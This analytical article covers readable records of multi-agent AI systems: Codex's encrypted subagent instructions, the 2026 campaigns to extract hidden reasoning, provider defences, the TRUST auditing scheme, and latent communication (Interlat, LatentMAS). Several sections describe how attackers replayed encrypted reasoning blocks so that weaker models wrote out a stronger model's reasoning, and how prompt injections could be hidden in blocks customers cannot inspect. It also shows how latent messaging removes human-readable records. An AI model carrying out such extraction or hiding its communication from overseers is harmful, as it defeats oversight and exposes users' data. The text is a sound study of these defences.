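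One difficulty with the proposal is that Codex can't produce the readable copy from the ciphertext. OpenAI's servers could send both versions, and the copy would then match the original exactly. Otherwise the lead agent would have to write each task twice, once for the subagent and once for the record. In the invented run of 9,500 tokens described earlier, writing the three instructions twice would add 900 tokens, about 9%. More seriously, the two texts could differ, and the developer couldn't check. The copy would be the lead agent's own account of what it had delegated, with the same weakness as other accounts that models give of themselves. The developer could still use it to catch many ordinary mistakes, such as the missing mobile app, if the lead agent repeated its instruction accurately.

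In Vaughan's view, encrypted delivery and readable records are separate concerns, so OpenAI could provide both without giving anything up. This holds if the encryption is meant to protect messages from alteration on their way to the subagent. But if OpenAI wants to stop customers from reading how its models delegate, a readable copy would defeat that purpose.

OpenAI had not adopted the proposal by the end of July. Vaughan reports that an OpenAI contributor declined the requested changes, saying the protocol was still under development. Version 0.145.0, released on 21 July, included work to stabilize MultiAgentV2, which fits that explanation. On 27 July, Vaughan found that the issue was still open and that OpenAI had not officially responded.

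### Theories about the reason

OpenAI has not publicly explained the encryption. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, published on OpenAI's site, refers readers to GitHub issues and pull requests for many of the finer details of Codex's design decisions. But pull request 26210 contains no reason for the encryption, according to *Codex Is Still Open Source*. All the explanations in circulation are therefore guesses by outsiders.

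The most common guess is that OpenAI encrypts the instructions to prevent distillation. A closely related guess is that it considers how its models divide up tasks a trade secret. Others have suggested that the encryption protects message integrity, or that it is a by-product of moving agent coordination into OpenAI's cloud.

The Decoder considers privacy as plausible a reason for the encryption as preventing distillation. OpenAI already gives customers encrypted reasoning, which means it doesn't have to store readable text on its servers. But privacy doesn't explain the change very well, because before June the instruction also passed through the customer's machine, in plain text, and OpenAI didn't need to store it then either. Encryption does hide the instruction from someone who steals the local files, but those files also contain readable commands, output and code.

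The need to detect tampering doesn't fully explain the encryption either, because a digital signature would reveal any tampering and leave the text readable. The design best fits the theories that OpenAI wants to hide the wording from its customers, or from competitors posing as customers. This is an inference from how the system works, and OpenAI may have had several reasons, or a technical one that outsiders don't know about.

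In a post about how it uses Codex internally, OpenAI says that security teams need telemetry that explains agents' behaviour, and that it preserves such data from its own agents. According to Vaughan, it has not disclosed whether its Compliance Platform, a service for enterprise customers, keeps readable copies of encrypted instructions. If it does, a large company could investigate the deleted file, but an individual developer could not. Vaughan also thinks the encryption conflicts with the European Union's record-keeping rules for high-risk AI systems, although the EU has postponed those rules until December 2027.

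### Ways around the encryption

The easiest way to get readable instructions in July was to use Luna, a less capable model. Developers could also avoid subagents and have one agent do the work in sequence. This might work nearly as well for short tasks, or for tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

Some of the other advice is doubtful. Vaughan suggests a setting that makes Codex ask for approval before it starts a subagent, and says the approval prompt contains the instruction before encryption. He also offers a hook, a small program that would copy the instruction when the lead agent calls the delegation tool. Both methods require the readable text to reach the developer's machine, which never happens if OpenAI encrypts the instruction on its servers. Vaughan himself warns that the hook may capture only ciphertext.

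A more dependable method is for the developer, rather than the lead agent, to delegate the work. The developer runs one Codex session to analyse the code and save its recommendations to a file, then starts a second session with a prompt based on that file. The second agent's instruction is an ordinary user prompt, which Codex stores in readable form. However, the developer has to write and maintain the program that coordinates the sessions and decide in advance how they will fit together.

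Developers could also ask each subagent to restate its task at the start of its report, since the report stays readable. This would expose an instruction that left out the mobile app. It would work less well if a subagent had misread a correct instruction, because the subagent would probably repeat the misreading.

### What OpenAI's newer interfaces return

It is unclear whether OpenAI has made the instructions between Codex agents readable again since July. The company has meanwhile documented two other ways for developers to run several agents. Both give developers more information about which agent did what than about what the agents told one another.

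One is a beta feature of the Responses API, the interface that developers' programs use to call OpenAI's models. As of November 2026, it works with all the GPT-5.6 models and several newer ones, up to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI labels each piece of output with the name of the agent that produced it, written as a path. For instance, /root/reviewer/tester is a subagent of /root/reviewer, which is a subagent of the lead agent, /root. OpenAI's sample code prints the lead agent's text for the user and sends the subagents' text to a separate log.

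Unlike Grok's subagents, these can also call functions the developer has written, so the developer's program receives those calls and can record them. But developers who save only the live stream may have an incomplete record, because the finished response can include items that the stream did not deliver separately.

The Responses API also has a list_agents action, which returns each agent's most recent task message. This appears to expose more than Codex does after pull request 33030, but the action exists to help agents coordinate, and developers may not be able to read the messages it returns.

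Delegation depth matters more here than it did in Codex in May. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on how many levels of subagents a run may have. If /root gives /root/reviewer wrong information and /root/reviewer passes it on to /root/reviewer/tester, a developer needs to read both instructions to find where the error began.

The other service, OpenAI's *Agents API*, is closer to Codex. It offers "durable cloud agents with a managed Codex harness", the harness being the software that runs the models and carries out their tool calls. A developer who follows a session live sees an event when an agent creates, messages, waits for or interrupts a subagent. As of October 2026, OpenAI warns that the stream is not a full transcript and that these coordination items "can omit message content", because they include the text of messages between agents only when it is available. A completed "create" or "wait"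 action does not mean that the subagent has finished its task.

Afterwards, the developer can retrieve saved items and turns, including each subagent's history. These records are particularly useful because all the agents in a session share one set of files, so the developer can't tell from a file's state which agent changed it. For any command, the developer can look up the turn in which it ran to find the ID of the subagent that ran it, or an empty value if it was the lead agent. In the earlier example, the developer could use this to identify the agent that deleted legacy_token.py.

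The saved history might not reveal the instruction given to a subagent. According to OpenAI's technical reference for the Agents API, dated September 2026, the content that agents exchange can be either plain text or encrypted, and the request that creates a subagent has a field for such content. Before relying on the service, a developer could run a short task with the intended model, retrieve the item that created the subagent, and check whether its content is plain text or encrypted.

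## The 2026 campaigns to extract hidden reasoning

Encryption prevents developers from reading what their agents wrote, but in the summer of 2026 it did not reliably stop people who wanted to copy the models. Outsiders found that they could get a provider's own models to write out encrypted reasoning in plain language. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, or people linked to it, tried this on a large scale. OpenAI's own tests found its newest models much harder to exploit this way. The value of that protection depends on how much a competitor can learn from the reasoning but not from the answers.

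### What reasoning adds to the answers

In distillation, a model called the student learns from text produced by another model, called the teacher. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, is about copying that often breaks the terms of use of the teacher's developer. The student's capability depends partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the copier can collect and how much computing power the copier has for training.

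The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning. The trainer gives the student a question *x* and the teacher's text, token by token (*y*₁ to *yₙ*), and adjusts the student to reduce

loss = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*yₙ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₙ*₋₁)]

Here *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, so the loss is high wherever that probability is low. The student is trained to produce the teacher's text, so it practises the steps leading to an answer only if that text includes the chain of thought.

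Suppose the teacher is asked why a shop's payment program sometimes charges customers twice. It might answer that the program repeats a payment after a timeout without checking whether the first attempt went through. Its chain of thought might contain a wrong guess about the database, a test that rules the database out, and the observation that every double charge follows a timeout. A student that sees this reasoning as well as the answer can learn a way of searching for bugs in addition to the cause of this one.

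The abandoned attempts that make a chain of thought tedious to read are therefore useful for training. The security firm Xint considers raw reasoning much richer training data than final answers for this reason, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. Raw reasoning is also longer than the final answer. In the invented run of 9,500 tokens, a student model would have 500 tokens to imitate from the answer and 7,500 from the agents' chains of thought.

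### OpenAI's two students

OpenAI's November 2026 post *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study in which the company tried to measure how much a student model gains from a teacher model's exact reasoning. Each training run started from the same pretrained student and used the teacher's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version of the student learned from what users normally see: final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions. The other had access to the teacher's exact reasoning and, after supervised fine-tuning, generally did better on cybersecurity tests.

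OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish news report on the post, after this training the exact-reasoning student now led only at the highest amount of compute tested (the work a student may do on a problem before answering). With less compute, the student trained on ordinary visible material did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports only that the advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets", which makes it sound more general than it was.

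The later result is probably more relevant, because a serious competitor would not stop after the first round of training. It suggests that exact reasoning gives an advantage only under some conditions, though this could still matter to someone who wants to find software vulnerabilities and can pay for the most compute. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills, which is fair if read as a tentative claim. The comparison measures only what exact reasoning adds, not how much a student can learn from the visible material alone.

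Competitors may be able to learn a considerable amount from the visible material. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes models that reconstruct a detailed chain of thought from a question, an answer and, if available, a reasoning summary. On mathematics, science and programming tests, student models trained on these reconstructions did better than those trained on answers and summaries. A competitor could therefore get more out of the visible material than OpenAI's first student did. Providers can make this harder by returning less, but customers then get less too. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) models the conflict as a game between a teacher that has to remain useful and a student that adapts to its defences.

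### July 2026

The main source for the July campaign is OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September. OpenAI first noticed a small number of requests on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it recorded 16,000 requests that matched a pattern for extracting reasoning, from more than 4,000 users. It then found related prompts from a wider cluster of more than 15,000 users, and says it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July.

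Users in the two-day peak sent an average of fewer than four such requests each, so a single account would hardly have stood out by volume. This may be why OpenAI looks for patterns across accounts. One method was to copy encrypted reasoning from one conversation and ask a model in another conversation to transcribe it. The operators did not break the encryption or get into a database of conversations.

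OpenAI describes attempts, some of which may have failed. Its post does not give the success rate, the models targeted, or the number of users linked to Moonshot, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out. The peak was not unusually large for a distillation campaign. Google has reported a campaign of over 100,000 requests against Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one of over 13 million exchanges, which it attributes to the Chinese developer MiniMax. However, a request that yields a full chain of thought may be worth more than one that yields an answer.

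OpenAI attributes "a core cluster" of the July activity to individuals associated with Moonshot. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI was unsure whether all the operators belonged to a single actor. Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence for the link. Anthropic gave a more specific reason for attributing an earlier campaign against Claude to Moonshot, which was that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check that data either, and both accusers compete with Moonshot.

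#### Moonshot's denial and Anthropic's September report

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot distilled its new model, Kimi K3, from Anthropic's models. In July, before OpenAI's post, Moonshot denied that it had created K3 by distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, did not yet accuse Moonshot of copying OpenAI's models, and said it was "too early" to know. On 23 July, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the distillation claims, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

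K3 was already public before the requests of 24 and 25 July, so they could not have shaped that version, but they could have helped with a later model. The denial and OpenAI's accusation can therefore both be true.

In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using 5,380 fraudulent accounts to relay almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. According to *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Xakep, Anthropic said that Kimi presented Claude's answers as its own and that Moonshot kept some of the conversations to train a reasoning model. Anthropic also said that Moonshot saved Claude's encrypted reasoning and got Claude to turn it back into full chains of thought in new sessions.

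If Anthropic is right, these customers did not know which company's model was handling their requests. A run record might have shown them the calls to Claude, but Moonshot would have controlled that record and could have left the calls out.

### Why encrypted reasoning was recoverable

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic send customers encrypted blocks of reasoning, which the companies' servers decrypt when a customer's program sends them back. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) tested all three companies' servers and found that they did not adequately restrict a block to the conversation, customer and model it came from. In July 2026, the servers accepted genuine blocks from earlier conversations and from other customers, and in many cases passed one model's reasoning to another model.

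This meant that customers could not read a block, but if anyone sent it back, a model received a readable version. The reasoning stayed secret only if that model refused to reveal it. Providers train their strongest models extensively to refuse such requests, but often train their small, cheap models much less. The researchers could therefore take encrypted reasoning from a strong model and get a weaker model from the same company to write it out.

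The providers probably let models read one another's reasoning blocks for convenience, so that a customer can switch models mid-conversation and the provider can reroute a request without losing the earlier reasoning. The Gemini models in the test could all use one another's reasoning. GPT-5.6 models could use reasoning from earlier generations, but the earlier models could not use theirs. Among the Claude models, only Fable 5 produced reasoning that no other model could use.

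Panfilov and colleagues can't prove that the recovered text matches the hidden originals, because they never saw them. On 120 programming problems, they compared the length of the recovered text with the provider's count of reasoning tokens. The two usually agreed closely, and the recovered text was more detailed than the official summaries. The check assumes that providers count tokens exactly. That assumption looks weakest for Google, whose counts for Gemini 2.5 Flash differed widely from what Tran and Kiela estimated from the visible reasoning.

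#### Secrets in published logs

The same weakness exposed customers' private data. Developers often publish logs of their coding sessions, including encrypted blocks that they can't read themselves. Panfilov and colleagues collected 315,320 of these blocks from public repositories and recovered 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, or about one item for every 570 blocks. Of these, 62 access keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses came from real user sessions. Some of the personal information came from the model's memory and did not appear in the user's input.

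Encryption meant to keep reasoning secret can also keep people from noticing that they are exposing their own data. A developer who removes passwords from a log before publishing it can miss one inside an encrypted block, though an ordinary text search would find it if the reasoning were readable. The researchers also found that reasoning can contain hazardous information even when the visible answer refuses a dangerous request, and that an attacker could hide a prompt injection in a block that the customer can't inspect.

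#### Did Kimi K3 learn from Claude's reasoning?

Once the researchers had Claude's reasoning in readable form, they looked for traces of it in other models. They gave open-weight models the opening words of a recovered chain of thought and compared what the models wrote next with the original. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports that the test used 90 questions and that, for some prompts, K3's continuations closely resembled the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no such resemblance to Claude.

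According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI*, an Italian news report, K3 was up to about a million times more likely than the model ranked closest to it to produce some passages of Claude's and GPT's reasoning. Small differences per token can produce a ratio this large, because probabilities multiply over a passage. If one model gives each token a probability about 15% higher than another model does, it is roughly a million times more likely to produce a 100-token passage (1.15¹⁰⁰ is roughly a million).

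The comparison with other models makes it unlikely that every capable model reasons like Claude. But K3 could have picked up the style from Claude's visible answers, or from data other people had collected. The researchers write that their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

### The fixes

The researchers ran their tests in early July and published on 10 August. By then the providers had acknowledged their report, and the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. Anthropic said it had begun building short-term mitigations. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses and fixed the flaw that let someone recover another user's reasoning from an encrypted block. It also strengthened the separation between customers and between model families, and added checks that hold back output if it seems to contain hidden reasoning. The July campaign began before the paper came out, so its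 operators had evidently found a related method without it.

OpenAI's August fixes were incomplete. Xint discovered that month that it could still recover reasoning through compaction, the feature that compresses a long conversation into an encrypted block. OpenAI fixed this on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. TecnoAndroid describes another study, from 30 September, in which researchers recovered reasoning from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol through other companies that offer access to the models. OpenAI said at the time that it was working to give models on partners' servers the same protection as those on its own service.

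GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI introduced on 17 November, have more extensive defences. OpenAI trained them to recognize and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning while still explaining their answers. Separate classifiers check the models' inputs and outputs, including the data they send to tools. The servers tie each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and older models with weaker protection can't read that reasoning.

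OpenAI tested the result with automated attacks that adapted to the system's responses. ITHome's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report, says these were black-box attacks, in which the attackers could not see the system's internals, and that the figures combine results from six attacker models.

| Reasoning under attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
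| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

An attacker would choose whichever route works best. Against the old safeguards, the best route was to target reasoning from an earlier request, and 16,000 attempts at that success rate would have recovered about 8,640 chains of thought. Against the new safeguards, the best route is to target reasoning from the current request, and the same number of attempts would recover about 144. The attacker would need about 60 times as many attempts per chain. This is a large improvement, but much smaller than the 270-fold drop in the first row suggests.

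These are internal tests and cover only the kinds of attack that OpenAI's testers and their attacker models devised. Xint's discovery shows how an overlooked feature can undo a fix that works elsewhere. The table's two columns also cover different models, so they don't show how much each defence contributed. OpenAI is applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, where their effect would be easier to isolate.

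The defences have a drawback for developers. If a program changes an earlier message, OpenAI's servers discard all the reasoning that came after it. Software that coordinates several agents may edit their histories to save tokens or remove errors. An agent that loses its reasoning this way would have to work from the visible conversation, and might repeat work the customer has already paid for.

### Safety or business

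OpenAI presents extraction mainly as a safety problem. A student model can acquire a teacher's skill at finding software flaws without learning to refuse criminal requests, and could then help with attacks the teacher would have blocked. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same argument. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, treats such copying as a threat to national security at a time when export controls leave Chinese developers short of computing power.

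The companies also have a commercial interest in making their models expensive to copy. This motive is hard to separate from safety because both usually lead to the same policy. If safety were the only concern, a provider might hide reasoning about cybersecurity and biology but show it for tax forms or holiday plans. OpenAI hides it for all of them. Its study partly supports this policy, since it concerned the possibility that a student model learns offensive skills from harmless programming work. That argument could justify hiding much technical reasoning, but it is hard to extend to holiday plans.

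It is also unclear how much danger distillation adds, a question that Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask before they impose new restrictions. If a competitor could reach similar abilities a few months later by other means, secrecy would only delay it by those months. OpenAI's student study doesn't answer the question, because once both students had further training, the one trained on ordinary visible outputs did as well or better at most levels of compute. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defends distillation as an important principle of open-source development and says that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage, but he also has a commercial interest, since Meta releases open-weight models.

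O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and that it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so hiding it lets a faulty process run for longer. This is a good argument against hiding reasoning in general, but it is weaker against the November changes, because OpenAI's customers already received only summaries and still have those along with the tool calls.

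On balance, the safety argument justifies withholding full reasoning traces from anonymous accounts that can collect thousands of them. The argument is weaker for the short instructions that Codex encrypts, because OpenAI's study tested the value of exact reasoning, not of messages between agents. It does not justify withholding reasoning from a trustworthy auditor. Providers can share it under conditions, such as limits on how the UK's AI Security Institute may handle it.

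### TRUST: many auditors with a piece each

Another possibility is to divide the reasoning among auditors so that none of them can copy it. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, propose a system that works as follows:

1. A provider submits a chain of thought, including tool calls.
2. The system breaks it into small segments and maps how they depend on one another, from the overall goal down to single operations.
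3. It sends each segment to several auditors of a suitable kind: programs for arithmetic, language models for moderately difficult steps, and people for the hardest ones.
4. The auditors vote on their own segments without seeing the others. Each first submits a coded version of the vote and reveals it later, so that nobody can copy another auditor's choice.
5. The system combines the votes into a verdict on the whole chain and records them on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can rewrite. The reasoning itself stays in separate storage.

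Huang and colleagues claim that this gives correct verdicts even if up to 30% of participants are malicious. Their model of the voting shows what the claim depends on. Let *ρ* be the share of human auditors who deliberately vote wrongly and *ε* the error rate of the honest ones. A randomly chosen human vote is then correct with probability

(1 − *ρ*)(1 − *ε*)

In one of the paper's examples, *ρ* is 10% and *ε* is 30%, so a vote is correct 63% of the time. With a simple majority rule, five people would judge a segment correctly about 73% of the time, and 25 people about 91%. If *ρ* rises to 30%, a single vote is correct only 49% of the time. The majority would then be wrong more often than right, and adding auditors would make it worse. The guarantee would have to come from more accurate people or from segments that people don't check. In the example, language models err 5% of the time. The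 model assumes that programs make no errors and that neither programs nor language models are ever malicious. It also assumes that auditors err independently, which is doubtful for language models with similar training.

Payments are meant to keep auditors honest. In the paper's example, a correct vote earns 6 units and an incorrect one risks a penalty of 8. An honest auditor with a 30% error rate gains 3 units per segment on average, while a malicious one loses 4. This would deter people who vote dishonestly for the money, but a company that wants to discredit a competitor's model or get a bad model approved might accept the loss.

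Huang and colleagues tested the system on chains of thought from GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen, with questions in mathematics, medicine, science and the humanities. They report that it found flaws in the reasoning and withstood dishonest auditors better than centralized auditing did. One test used 200 samples in which the correctness of each step was known. The work of several agents is harder to judge in pieces. In the earlier deleted-file example, one segment would show that a search of the web app found no references to legacy_token.py, and another would show that the agent deleted an unused file. Both steps look sound to someone who hasn't read the instruction and doesn't know about the mobile app.

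Dividing the reasoning among auditors also gives limited protection against copying. In TRUST, auditor seats are anonymous, and one company could hold many of them. If a company holds a share *f* of the seats and each segment goes to *k* randomly chosen seats, the company sees a given segment with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*. With five auditors per segment, a company with 10% of the seats would see about 41% of the reasoning, and one with 30% would see about 83%. Auditors have to put up a deposit, so holding many seats costs more than opening ordinary accounts, but the operators of the 2026 campaigns used thousands of those accounts. A provider that fears distillation would therefore want to know who its auditors are, and could then let one of them read the whole chain of thought under contract.

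## Agents that exchange internal states instead of text

An auditor can read a chain of thought only if the agent wrote one. In latent communication, agents skip some or all of the writing and pass one another arrays of numbers from inside the model. Comparing these agents with others that send ordinary messages gives an estimate of how readable messages affect performance. In these tests, the agents that sent text took much longer and used many more tokens, but were only slightly less accurate.

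### Embeddings, hidden states and the key-value cache

*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen methods and sorts them partly by the kind of numbers the agents exchange. When a model reads a token, it first looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token appears. The embedding then passes through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from earlier tokens. A layer's output for one token is called a hidden state. After a few layers, the hidden state for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one as its next input.

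The key-value cache stores two more lists of numbers that the model computes for every token in each layer, a key and a value. To process a new token, the model compares it with the stored keys to find which earlier tokens matter, then uses their values. The cache means the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token.

When agents communicate in text, the sender generates a message one token at a time, and the receiver then runs the same tokens through its own layers. Generating the message usually takes longer than reading it, because the receiver can process the tokens in parallel.

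### Seventeen bits and 65,536 bits

The usual argument for latent communication starts from a comparison of sizes. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most

log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

That is nearly 3,900 times as much. Liu puts the two figures at about 15 and 40,000 bits.

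The larger number is a storage size, however, and the usable information can be far smaller. Suppose the sender's input is a 100-token question. A model with fixed weights turns the same question into the same hidden state every time, apart from small rounding differences. There can't be more distinct states than distinct questions, so the state carries at most 100 tokens × 17 bits per token = 1,700 bits about the question. A receiver that runs the same model on the same question could compute the same state.

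Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, make a more cautious estimate. They assume that a state combines as many features as it has dimensions, and that each feature is present, absent or reversed. A state with 4,096 dimensions then has 3⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible values, or about 6,500 bits, and could replace about 377 tokens. This estimate still counts every theoretically possible state, including any that a model never produces or a receiver can't use.

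Comparing one hidden state with one token also understates how much information text can carry, because agents send many tokens. A 200-token report can carry up to 3,400 bits. But as Liu points out, a hidden state retains the alternative tokens and their probabilities, which the model discards when it chooses a token. The state also contains the results of computation that the receiver would otherwise have to repeat. Only experiments can show how much this helps.

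### Interlat

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, built a system called Interlat, in which one agent plans a task and another carries it out. They tested it mainly on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating some food and putting it on a table. The receiver has 20 actions to finish a chore. In the full-length version:

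1. The sender writes a plan in ordinary language. Just before it produces each token, the software saves the last layer's hidden state, so a 400-token plan yields 400 states.
2. An adapter, which is a small trained network, rescales the states and converts them into a form the receiver can use.
3. The software inserts them into the receiver's input after the description of the task, where the embeddings of a written message would normally go.
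4. The receiver writes its actions in words.

A model can't interpret such input without training. Du and colleagues trained the receiver to reduce

loss = task error − *a* × separation + *b* × departure from the plan

where *a* and *b* set the weight of each term. The task error is low when the receiver predicts the right actions. Separation measures how much its predictions change when the software swaps in a message from a different task. Rewarding it keeps the receiver from ignoring the message. The receiver could also increase separation by producing odd words, so the last term penalizes predictions that stray from those based on the written plan.

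During training, the software also replaced varying portions of the message with embeddings of the plan's own words, which gave the receiver familiar input to start from. Without this gradual introduction, the success rate on the "seen" tasks fell from 70.5% to 33.1% for the receiver with 7 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). Without the adapter, it was 4.1%.

In the full-length version, the sender still has to write out the whole plan, so Du and colleagues trained another sender that writes nothing. It feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input and repeats this for a fixed number of steps, as few as 8. They kept the receiver unchanged and trained the sender so that its short message would lead the receiver to the right actions and produce predictions like those from the full-length message. They also trained it so that, once the receiver had processed both messages,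 the short one would point in a similar overall direction to the full-length one.

#### How much better than a written plan?

The fairest text baseline is a receiver that Du and colleagues trained to work from complete written plans. The table shows its success rate on ALFWorld alongside those of a receiver given full-length hidden states and a receiver given no plan.

| Receiver | Tasks | No plan | Written plan | Hidden states |
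|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Seen | 57.1% | 57.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Unseen | 50.3% | 50.8% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Seen | 65.7% | 67.1% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Unseen | 62.7% | 64.9% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Seen | 67.2% | 69.4% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Unseen | 70.3% | 70.8% | 70.9% |

Receivers do better with hidden states than with text in every row of the table, but on unseen tasks the two larger receivers gain half a percentage point or less. Some of the advantage may also come from the training, which included a separation term with no counterpart in the text baseline. When Du and colleagues removed that term, the 7-billion-parameter receiver succeeded in 58.8% of seen and 60.7% of unseen tasks, less often than with a written plan.

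On the mathematics problems in MATH, written plans scored higher than hidden states overall (38.4% against 36.9%), but hidden states scored higher on the hardest level (15.8% against 15.1%). Du and colleagues suggest that language helps on easier problems by narrowing the search, but makes a model commit too early on difficult ones. The 0.7-point lead on the hardest level is weak evidence for this explanation.

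The 7-billion-parameter receiver did about as well with messages from the wrong task as with no message, which suggests that it used the content of the states. The evidence is weaker for the smallest receiver, which succeeded in 57.2% of unseen tasks with white noise in the message and 57.5% with the intact message.

Interlat's headline speed-up of up to 24 times compares its full-length message, which took 9.19 seconds to generate, with its 8-state message, which took 0.39 seconds. The 8-state message came from a sender without compression training, and with it the receiver succeeded in 57.5% of unseen tasks, compared with 62.2% when the same system sent no message. The trained sender had a better trade-off between speed and success. With 64 states, it matched the written plan on seen tasks in 1.16 seconds, about an eighth of the time, but was three percentage points worse on unseen tasks.

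### LatentMAS

Zou and colleagues' system, LatentMAS, passes on the key-value cache and needs no training. An agent reads the question and its instructions, and the software takes the last hidden state *h* and converts it into something that resembles an embedding:

*e* = *hW*

The software computes the matrix *W* once, from the tables the model uses to read and write tokens. The agent takes *e* as its next input, produces a new hidden state, and repeats this for up to 80 steps. The software then copies the keys and values from every layer and places them before the next agent's own. That agent continues as if it had already processed everything the previous agent did. Only the last agent writes text.

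Zou and colleagues tested two designs on nine sets of questions in mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming. In the sequential design, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work one after another. In the hierarchical design, agents for mathematics, science and code each tackle the question, and another agent combines their work. The models were Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion. These are some results for the 14-billion model in the sequential design:

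| Test | Measure | One agent | Text agents | LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Correct | 83.7% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| | Output tokens | 1,118 | 3,324 | 644 |
| | Seconds per run | 536 | 3,729 | 1,952 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | Correct | 64.7% | 80.3% | 80.7% |
| | Output tokens | 1,746 | 3,444 | 1,841 |
| | Seconds per run | 1,360 | 4,142 | 1,420 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | Correct | 68.5% | 72.8% | 75.7% |
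| | Output tokens | 1,858 | 4,971 | 1,621 |
| | Seconds per run | 2,410 | 8,728 | 2,400 |

The accuracy gain of up to 14.6% that Zou and colleagues report in their abstract is an average gain over a single agent. Over text agents, they report average gains of 2.8% for the sequential design and 4.6% for the hierarchical one. Averaging the 30 comparisons in their tables for each design gives smaller gains of 1.4 and 0.9 percentage points. In relative terms, the hierarchical gain is only about 1.5%, still below the reported 4.6%. Some individual gains also reflect very few problems. Two of the test sets contain 30 competition problems each, so a gain of 3.3 points on either is one more correct answer.

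LatentMAS used 70.8% fewer output tokens than the sequential text agents and 83.7% fewer than the hierarchical ones, and ran about four times as fast as either. However, the token count leaves out the latent steps. On GSM8K with the 4-billion-parameter model, the hierarchical version of LatentMAS used 555 tokens, all from the last agent, while the text agents used 3,098. Counting 80 latent steps for each of the other three agents would raise the total to 795 and lower the saving from 82% to 74%. LatentMAS was also slower than a single agent on most tests, so a customer who doesn't need several agents would generally gain no speed from using it.

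#### Were the text agents good opponents?

The text agents used the same models and division of roles as LatentMAS, which makes them a reasonable comparison. They were not strong by current standards. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the agents answered self-contained questions without searching the web. Zou and colleagues capped each output at 2,048 tokens for the easier tests and 4,096 for the medical and programming ones. An agent that writes out its reasoning can reach the cap before it answers. The single agent had one output allowance while the groups had several, and Tran and Kiela's equal-token comparison suggests that this difference matters.

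Zou and colleagues tested latent messages separately from latent reasoning by having agents built on the 8-billion-parameter model reason in text but pass on their caches instead of text messages. These agents scored 90.1% on GSM8K, 68.0% on MBPP+ and 71.2% on MedQA, below the 92.3%, 69.5% and 75.0% scored by ordinary text agents. Accuracy improved only when the agents also stopped writing out their reasoning, which would otherwise provide most of the readable record.

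### A debate inside one model

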